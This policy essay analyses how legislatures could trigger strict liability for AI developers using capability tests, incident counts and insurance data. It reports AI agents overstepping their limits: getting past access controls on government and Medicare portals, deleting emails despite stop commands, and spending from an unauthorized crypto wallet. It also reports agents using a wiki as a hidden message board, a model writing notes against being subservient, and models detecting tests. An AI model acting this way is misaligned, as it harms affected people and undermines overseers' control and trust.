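Some of these policies set a threshold at a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies.

To apply such a threshold to biology, evaluators start with a threat, such as a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. They can't ask volunteers to make one, so they choose substitute tasks, such as a simulation of the main steps. Some novices attempt the simulation with the model's help and others without it. The score is how much the model raises their success rate. Someone must then judge how high a score is dangerous.

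A trigger clause has to state the standard of proof as well as the score, because the same test result can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose five of 50 novices succeed at a task without the model, and 15 of another 50 succeed with it. The success rate triples, so the model seems to have crossed a threshold set at doubling, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.2 to 7.6. A civil court would probably accept that the model at least doubles success, because the court only has to find this more likely than not, while a scientist who wanted 95 percent confidence would not accept it.

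It also has to justify the choice of a doubling. A simulation leaves out some obstacles a real attacker would face, and the trial does not show how much a doubling would increase the danger outside the laboratory.

### Working back from an acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set how likely a given harm is allowed to be. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

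A legislature could choose an acceptable risk and work back to the AI capability that would exceed it. Suppose 100 novices try to make a deadly pathogen each year, and each has a 1 in 1 million chance of success without AI. The yearly risk that at least one succeeds is then about 1 in 10,000. If legislators will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000, the capability threshold is a model that doubles each novice's chance.

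But nobody knows the first two numbers. If each novice's chance without AI is really 1 in 100,000, a model could raise it by only a tenth before exceeding the same limit, and a trial with 100 volunteers could not detect an effect that small.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but too hard to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates to help set them. A capability test is a better guide than training compute to the risk that remains after reasonable care, but it doesn't measure that risk.

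### What a trigger based on METR's time horizon would have done

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of general ability called the 50 percent time horizon. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and records how long human experts need for each one. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

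GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. This figure is based on how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 worked alone. GPT-5 also didn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

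If a legislature had passed a law in early 2025 to introduce strict liability once METR measured a time horizon of eight hours, a full working day, the date strict liability began would have depended on details that few legislators would think to specify.

| Number that must reach eight hours | Result |
|---|---|
| Upper end of METR's range | Met in December 2025 by Claude Opus 4.5 (20 hours 25 minutes) |
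| Central estimate | Met in February 2026 by Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) |
| Central estimate, using the least favorable alternative curve | Narrowly missed by Claude Opus 4.6 (about 7 hours 50 minutes) |
| 80 percent time horizon | Missed by Claude Opus 4.6 (about 1 hour 10 minutes) |

The third row reflects a March note in which METR (2026) said that other reasonable curves would lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent, and that the limited choice of tasks often makes estimates too high or too low by a factor of two. A cautious legislature might have required the lower end of the range to reach eight hours. With a twofold error, the central estimate would have had to reach 16 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

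METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements 11 days after it added Claude Opus 4.6. A statute would need to specify whether a correction can undo a trigger.

The error range would shift the trigger date only slightly, though. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the updated data, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, so an error of a factor of two would move the trigger by less than four months. That is short compared with the years a lawsuit over the finding could take.

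A longer time horizon would have made the problem worse. At the recent pace, models would have gone from 12 hours to 40, a working week, by about the end of the summer of 2026. METR's tasks could not have shown this reliably, so legislators might have missed a 40-hour trigger just when models reached it. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the abilities most useful for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

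The new tasks also showed that models did better at some kinds of work than others. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trigger for stricter liability based on open-ended tasks like this one would have been met later than one based on programming, or not at all.

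A time horizon would not have helped the patient in the hospital case, because deleting duplicate files is an easy job and the agent did it badly. A longer time horizon matters more for harms that require sustained skilled work, such as a complex cyberattack.

METR doesn't test every model. In the summer of 2026, its list still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. A legislature that wanted to use time horizons would have to appoint and pay someone to test every model the law covered.

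### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

One of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy covers AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which could lead to systems that improve faster than people can check them. The company meets the threshold if it either observes this acceleration or expects it. In an amended filing for its share sale, dated November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

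METR had published an assessment five days earlier, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

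Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Results from unreleased models also mattered. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

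A court could use Anthropic's statement more easily than METR's estimate. American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, so an injured person could cite the filing to show that Anthropic expected its models to speed up AI research. That would help in a negligence case about harm that resulted from the acceleration. The statement would also satisfy a trigger that applied whenever a developer said it had met its own threshold, but the developer would then set the legal threshold and could change it.

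METR's estimate would be harder to use because of its range. If a statute required progress to have doubled in speed, the best estimate would exactly equal the threshold. A judge would have little reason to think the true figure was higher, so whoever had to prove the doubling would probably lose. If the statute required a speed-up of only 1.5 times, the same report would probably be enough. If it also required AI to have caused the speed-up, the parties would dispute that too. Anthropic attributed an earlier jump in its models' abilities to human research but withheld the details.

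A judge can order a company to hand over confidential evidence and restrict who sees it. METR said publicly which important evidence it could not discuss, so a plaintiff's lawyer would know what to ask for. But full disclosure might not settle what the evidence shows. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

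Access still seems to have improved the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the report relied on a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk teams have. A government agency with similar access could make a finding before anyone was hurt, which a court can't do.

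Faster AI research is weak evidence of how often a model on the market will hurt someone, so it is a better reason to bring forward a decision about liability than to change the rule automatically. If AI progress doubles in speed, a review due in five years will come after ten years' worth of progress at the old pace.

### Could perplexity work as a common measure?

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that involves no tasks. A language model predicts the next token by giving every possible token a probability. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave that token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss on the text. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better prediction.

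*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and not cross each one until they can monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

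*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed such limits on November 30. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal resembles an evidence trigger, but it is missing those parts.

A fixed perplexity limit would avoid one problem with a fixed limit on training compute. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach the same perplexity, so the same compute limit corresponds to better predictors over time.

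Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. Developers can change a model's loss by changing the training or the test format. A limit on loss would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

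Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, support the first objection. The right-hand column is Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, which was more capable. It would also have failed to reflect years of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

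Comparing companies is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 100 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit for this reason. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference is easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct the example above. Developers would also have to use the same test text, but each now measures its models on its own private code.

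Even with perfectly comparable scores, someone would still have to judge which score marks danger, as in the last step of the biology example. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A legislature could use perplexity alongside compute to decide which models need testing, but it has no basis yet for starting strict liability at 0.70 rather than 0.75.

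### A low score proves less than a high one

A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test has the ability to do it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found out how to bring it out.

Test results depend heavily on the tools, instructions and surrounding software that evaluators give a model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore makes separate forecasts for low and high effort. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 25 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The model scores 10 percent with the developer's basic setup, but 40 percent after an outside team spends a month on better tools. The law should use the second score because it better reflects what a criminal group could do with the model. It could require evaluators to put in as much effort as a well-funded attacker would, and to repeat the test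 when better tools appear.

A test also stops being useful once every new model scores close to 100 percent, because the result no longer distinguishes a slightly better model from a much more dangerous one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, notes that individual benchmarks are reaching this point increasingly quickly. A legislature that names a particular test in a statute may have to amend it within a year or two. The legislature could instead define the ability being tested and let an agency choose the tests, though developers would then have more to dispute in court.

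Studies that compare people working with and without AI can have trouble recruiting participants. METR (2026) reported in February that its study of how much AI speeds up programmers had become less reliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Biology trials that need novices to work without a model could have the same problem.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports more signs of this than before. Good behavior in a test may therefore not continue after release.

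Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, concluded in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them. This weakness mainly makes low scores less reliable as a basis for liability rules. A law could make a high score trigger strict liability and keep other triggers for models that score low on every test, since low scores don't prove that a model is safe.

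### What safeguards change

In the biology example, a model that triples a novice's chance of success adds about 2 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, twice what the legislators would tolerate. If an attack would do $20 billion of harm, the added expected loss is $4 million a year. If the developer blocks 90 percent of the people who ask for this help, the added risk falls to 0.2 in 10,000 and the added expected loss to $400,000 a year. The model would still triple a novice's chance of success in the capability test, so a trigger based on that test would introduce strict liability even though the added risk is well within the limit.

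By Weil's reasoning, this false trigger would cost the developer little, since it should expect to pay only $400,000 a year if the safeguards work. The low cost is less reassuring if the developer responds by making the model refuse harmless biology questions, as Ramakrishnan fears.

Safeguards can also fail suddenly. If someone publishes a way around the block, the added risk can return to 2 in 10,000 with no change in the model's score. People who can download a model can also remove many of its safeguards. A trigger should therefore give a developer credit only for safeguards that evaluators have recently tried to defeat, and little or no credit for those that users can remove.

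If developers could escape strict liability after an accident by showing that they had good safeguards, courts would have to decide whether they had been careful enough, as they do under negligence. An official could avoid that by testing the safeguards before release and deciding then which rule applies. In the hospital case, the official would check whether the agent asks for confirmation before a mass deletion and whether it can reach the backups. Neither result depends on how capable the model is.

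## Can incidents, losses and insurance prices show when liability should become stricter?

Legislators may trust data on accidents, claims and insurance prices more than tests of what an AI model could do, because the data come from its use in the world. When the European Commission put off strict liability in 2022, it was relying on accident data to inform a later decision. Several organizations now count AI incidents, but they differ widely in what they count as an incident.

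### What the public counts contain

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about harm involving AI. It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to the nonprofit Globaia, which cites Stanford's AI Index. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added another 148 from May to July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of these, political manipulation for 25, and AI agents and cybersecurity for only 11. In one of the 11, which resembles the hospital case, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI safety director at Meta despite commands to stop.

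Most incidents in the database are weak evidence about the risk that remains when developers take care. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the same incidents and tags 51 percent of them as intentional. A deepfake scam, for example, may justify prosecuting the scammer, but it doesn't show that agents are unsafe.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a much larger count. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 entries on December 2, 2026, up from about 18,100 in early October. Language models sort news stories into incidents, which involve actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The entries for December 1 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit.

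Some events also appear twice. In October the monitor had two entries for one leak of personal data on 146 loan agents at Hyundai Capital in South Korea. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. If a statute used this total, long-running coverage of one event could push the total toward the threshold.

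Developers' own reports are closer to the evidence needed for a liability trigger. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

One published case can cover many events. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that, during training, left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. It did this 27 times, and OpenAI published it as one case. Under a law that made liability stricter at 20 incidents, OpenAI would have reached the threshold if each event counted as an incident, but not if each case did.

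Incident totals also depend on which companies publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, 24 of them from public documents. Twenty-one of those 24 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and the other three come from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show which company's agents misbehave more often.

| Source | Count in 2026 | What one entry can be |
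|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 148 added from May to July | A scam, a robotaxi crash or an agent deleting emails |
| OECD | About 19,533 by December 2 | A harm, or a warning about a possible harm |
| METR | 44 | Misbehavior by an agent in testing or real use |
| OpenAI | 19 by October 16 | One kind of misbehavior, however often it occurred |

### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose hospitals give AI agents 1 billion tasks in one year and have two serious incidents. The next year they give them 4 billion tasks and have five serious incidents. The count has risen, but the rate has fallen from 2 incidents per billion tasks to 1.25. A trigger set at five incidents would introduce strict liability even though agents had become safer per task.

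Aviation regulators can divide accidents by flights or hours flown, but AI has no agreed measure of use. Officials could divide AI incidents by tasks, users, hours or tokens, and the resulting rates would differ, because an agent may use as many tokens on one job as a chatbot uses on thousands of short answers. Developers also keep most of these figures private.

The OECD divides the number of AI incidents by the amount of AI news. By that measure, incidents have declined, even though they seem to attract more media attention. The OECD's percentage would fall if newspapers wrote twice as much about AI companies' share prices, even if AI were no safer.

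A falling injury rate doesn't settle whether liability should become stricter, because total harm can still rise. Five injured patients are worse than two, even if agents did four times as much work. Shavell argues for strict liability partly because it makes companies consider how much of a dangerous activity to carry on. A legislature needs a rate to judge whether the risk per task stays high even when developers are careful, but it can reasonably use a count if it is worried about the total harm nobody pays for.

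Incident counts based on press reports reflect media attention as well as harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of it, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go.

One editor can substantially affect how many incidents the AI Incident Database adds. It added 108 from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April, and 148 in the next three months. Part of that last increase, of more than a third, came about because Atherton, an editor, had become curious about fake videos in Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier examples. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which is equal to over a third of the increase. Many of the others describe older incidents. Of the first 122 entries in the batch, only 41 have dates in those three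 months, and one concerns a wrongful arrest in 2021.

Atherton says that these clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. The totals for past years also keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. A statute that used the database would need to specify whether incidents count in the year they happened or the year they were recorded, and when each year's count becomes final.

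### The twelve-week wait in Australia

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government agency concerned 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened non-public files as well as public ones, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

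*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes the anger in Canberra over the delay. The government was also slow. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) cites emails and texts that reveal delays and worries among officials, and the public learned of the breach about two weeks after the agency did.

If an Australian law had counted unauthorized access by AI agents toward a trigger for strict liability, and this breach had been the last incident needed, strict liability would have started at least 12 weeks late. Anyone injured by a similar agent in July or August would probably have had to prove negligence. A trigger based only on injuries would not have counted the breach.

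Reporting deadlines solve only part of this problem. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). California also allows 15 days, but it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is hurt. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. Fortune found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the incident but would not say when.

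A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident does not limit how long the incident can go undiscovered. In mid-October, OpenAI disclosed four cases from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. In one, on June 26, a model being tested paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

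A law could require developers to monitor their agents and keep the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators be able to obtain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. With logs, officials could at least establish when an incident happened, even if they heard about it months later.

OpenAI's disclosures are voluntary. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, set out how the company would choose and describe cases. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". Researchers and journalists had reported the wiki incident before OpenAI did. A developer could also deliberately withhold reports that might trigger stricter liability.

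### How often would a perfect count mislead?

Even if officials learned of every incident at once, chance would still cause errors. The numbers in this part are illustrative.

Begin with catastrophes, where the count so far may be zero. If each release of a model has a probability *p* of causing one, and releases are independent, the chance that *n* releases pass without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, and usually take a chance of 5 percent as the limit. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

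*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 releases without a catastrophe, the risk could therefore still be as high as 1 in 100 per release. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 releases without a catastrophe. Models also change between releases, so a clean record for old models is weaker evidence about new ones than the formula implies.

Serious incidents are common enough for officials to count, but small counts vary a lot by chance. If incidents are independent and average λ a year, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* in one year as λᵏe^(−λ)/*k*!. Say the average is 2, and legislators want strict liability if it doubles to 4. They can see only the yearly count, so they must choose a trigger count that is unlikely if the average is 2 and likely if it is 4.

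| Incidents in a year needed to trigger strict liability | False trigger (average still 2) | Missed trigger (average now 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 43% |
| 5 | 5% | 63% |
| 6 | 2% | 79% |

With a threshold of five, the law would tighten by mistake in about 5 percent of years. The chance of at least one false trigger within ten years is 42 percent, which matters if the change is permanent. After the danger has doubled, the count still stays below five in 63 percent of years, and the chance of missing the increase three years in a row is 25 percent.

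Shared flaws make false triggers more likely. One fault in a widely used agent could injure patients in five hospitals in the same week. If serious incidents still average 2 a year but always come in groups of five from a single fault, faults average 0.4 a year. The chance of at least one fault in a given year is then 33 percent, so a threshold of five incidents would produce a false trigger in about a third of years instead of a twentieth. The statute should specify whether five injuries from one fault count as one incident or five.

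Counting lesser incidents instead can make the trigger much more reliable, because there are more of them. If they are ten times as common as serious ones, they average 20 a year at first and 40 after the danger doubles. A threshold of 28 a year then gives about the same 5 percent chance of a false trigger, but the chance of missing the doubling falls from 63 percent to 2 percent. This works only if lesser incidents become more common when serious ones do.

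### Do small failures predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that workplaces had 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every serious injury. If AI had a fixed ratio like this, a legislature could estimate the risk of large failures by counting small ones.

Later experience has cast doubt on that idea. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken declining injury rates for a sign that its refineries were running safely. Preventing workers' slips and falls does little to prevent explosions, because they have different causes.

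Near misses are better evidence when they involve the same mechanism as the disaster. In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

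A similar incident preceded the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. Eighteen months later, the same combination of a stuck valve and reduced cooling wrecked the reactor at Three Mile Island.

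These examples were chosen with hindsight, and many other near misses that led to nothing go unmentioned. The American nuclear regulator assesses near misses more systematically. When equipment fails at a plant, the regulator's analysts calculate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. An event with a chance of at least 1 in a million counts as an accident precursor, and one with a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 counts as a significant precursor.

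Officials could try to estimate the chance that each AI incident would have become a catastrophe, then add up the year's estimates. If they judged that each of five break-ins by AI agents had had a 1 in 200 chance, the total would be 0.025 expected catastrophes, above the 0.01 threshold a legislature might set. Nuclear engineers base such estimates on detailed models of how valves, pumps and operators fail. Nobody has an equivalent for AI agents, so the 1 in 200 would be an expert's guess. If the true figure was 1 in 2,000, the total would be 0.0025, well below the threshold.

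The AI record offers one suggestive case. OpenAI said that before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it had already seen "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Most of the 19 cases on its disclosure page also date from May or June, although OpenAI did not know about some of them at the time. They look like the Dulles near miss because many involve the same behavior, in which an agent gets past a restriction to finish its task. Still, the Hugging Face attack was not a catastrophe, and a single sequence can't show how often minor break-ins lead to major ones.

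A count of lesser incidents should therefore include only those related to the danger the legislature is worried about. For example, unauthorized access by agents is a plausible warning of worse unauthorized access. Adding invented court citations and fake celebrity videos would raise the total and make the statistics look better, as in the last example, but those failures have little to do with that danger.

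### What an insurer's price can reveal

An insurer that sells liability cover to an AI developer loses money if it underestimates what it will pay out. It can also raise its price before an accident happens. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that insurers increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet the minimum rules. An AI insurer could likewise ask to see unpublished test results.

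A legislature could use four signals from insurers, but each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Signal | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More claims | Agents are hurting more people | A court ruling has made cases easier to win |
| Higher premiums | Insurers expect larger payouts | Hurricanes have used up insurers' capital |
| Exclusions from ordinary policies | Insurers fear losses they can't bear | They want to sell AI cover separately |
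| Refusals to insure | The risk is too high at any price | There is too little data to set a price |

Exclusions are the most visible of these today. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drawn up a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

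Verisk's wording for excluding AI is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. It is optional, so the share of policies that include it would be better evidence than its existence. Insurers similarly began to exclude data breaches from general policies in 2014, and a large market for separate cyber insurance developed. Specialist AI cover is developing in the same way. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

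A trigger based on insurers' refusals would also be easy to misread. One insurer may refuse a developer that another accepts, or a developer may find cover only with a low limit. The law would have to specify an amount, such as $500 million of cover for injuries to third parties, and how many insurers must refuse to provide it. In most states, regulators can read the exclusions in ordinary policies because insurers must file their wording. But insurers that specialize in unusual risks are often exempt, and they are the most likely to cover frontier developers.

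### Do insurers price catastrophes at all?

Insurers price hurricane and earthquake coverage using long records and physical models, but they have neither for AI catastrophes. A more basic problem is that insurance prices reflect losses only up to the policy limit.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. If a policy had a $300 million limit and the insured model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of harm, the expected harm would be $20 million, but the insurer would expect to pay only $300,000. If a more capable model could cause $200 billion of harm with the same probability, the expected harm would rise to $200 million, but the insurer would still expect to pay $300,000, so its price would not reflect the tenfold increase.

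Nuclear insurance premiums also don't reflect the full damage an accident could do, because the United States caps liability. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the damage itself.

Compulsory cover with a high limit, as Trout proposes, would make AI premiums more useful, because the price would reflect a much wider range of accidents. But even with a $15 billion limit, the price would not reflect whether an accident would cause $20 billion or $200 billion of harm. Insurance prices are therefore a reasonable signal of frequent, moderate losses but a poor signal of the disasters that most worry supporters of strict liability.

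### The injuries that never become claims

Claims data can also undercount injuries when the law starts with negligence. If carelessness is too hard or expensive to prove, many injured people won't sue, so their injuries will be missing from the figures that might lead a legislature to change the rule.

For example, suppose AI agents injure 400 people a year, with an average loss of $500,000 and a total harm of $200 million. Under strict liability, half of the victims recover their losses, and developers pay $100 million. Under negligence, only 5 percent do, and developers pay $10 million. If a legislature starts with negligence and sets its trigger at $50 million in annual damages, it won't switch to strict liability until annual harm reaches $1 billion, even though $200 million in harm would already produce twice the trigger amount under strict liability.

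Premiums are also a poor measure of harm, because liability insurers charge for what they expect their customers to owe. A company that causes ten million dollars of harm looks fairly safe to an insurer if it is likely to owe little of that amount.

The distortion is smaller where fault is easy to infer. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court could find fault because a self-driving car ran a red light, without examining its software. Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for plain malfunctions would bring more such cases into the data without adopting strict liability.

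A trigger could also depend on a change in damages paid instead of a fixed amount. If damages doubled from $10 million to $20 million while the share of victims who were compensated stayed at 5 percent, the harm would have doubled too. But a court ruling that raised that share to 10 percent would also double damages without any more injuries. Counting lawsuits filed instead would include people who lose or settle in secret, though not those who never sue, and a few law firms could push the count up.

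The best way around the circularity is to collect data on losses from insurers that pay without deciding whether the developer was at fault. In the hospital case, the patient's health insurer pays for three weeks of intensive care, and the hospital's cyber insurer may pay to rebuild the records. These insurers may not record that an AI agent caused the loss, so a legislature could require them to record this on their claim forms now, while negligence still applies.

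## How can the evidence stay reliable when it raises the developer's own liability?

Much of the evidence that could set off a trigger comes from the companies it would affect, and Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits already gives them reasons not to look for it. A company that tests its product and records the results can later show a jury that it was careful. But the same record can help a plaintiff prove that the product causes a particular harm and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced this problem. In many dangerous industries, regulators counter it by requiring companies to test and disclose. AI developers face much less regulatory pressure to do so, although they employ most of the people who could discover the risks.

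Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence that a model caused their injury would cost the developer more. Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing between running a model on its own servers, where logs record how people use it, and letting anyone download it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never find out which model it was. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer the riskier, downloadable release under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence a jury could hold that choice against it.

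Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful about disclosure. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough safety records can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. That makes sense under negligence, where the records are evidence of care. Once a trigger has introduced strict liability, a company can no longer defeat a victim's claim by showing good records, though they may still help it get insurance or avoid punitive damages.

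### When one report changes the rule

A damaging report normally helps people injured by the fault it describes. If the report also meets a threshold for strict liability, it helps everyone the developer injures afterward, even through unrelated faults. In the earlier example of underreported claims, AI agents did $200 million of harm a year, and developers paid $10 million of it under negligence and $100 million under strict liability. If one developer had caused all the harm, the report that met the threshold would cost that developer another $90 million a year.

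The developer might prefer not to run tests that could increase its own liability. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding evidence that would trigger strict liability. Its expected cost is then $19 million in the first year, so the developer will run it voluntarily only if the chance to fix the fault early is worth more than that.

The incentives also depend on whose liability changes. Suppose ten developers share the $200 million of harm equally, so strict liability would cost each an extra $9 million a year.

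| | Trigger for one developer | Trigger for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the decisive report to the developer that files it | $9 million | $9 million |
| Yearly cost to its nine rivals | None, and they may gain customers | $81 million in total |
| Do rivals gain by exposing a hidden incident? | Yes | Usually not |
| Who benefits when a developer prevents an incident? | That developer | All ten developers |

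A trigger that applies to a single developer gives that developer the most direct incentive to conceal incidents. If three incidents start strict liability, a developer that has reported two knows that reporting a third will make it strictly liable. But it also has a strong reason to prevent a third incident, and its rivals have a reason to tell officials about any incident it hides.

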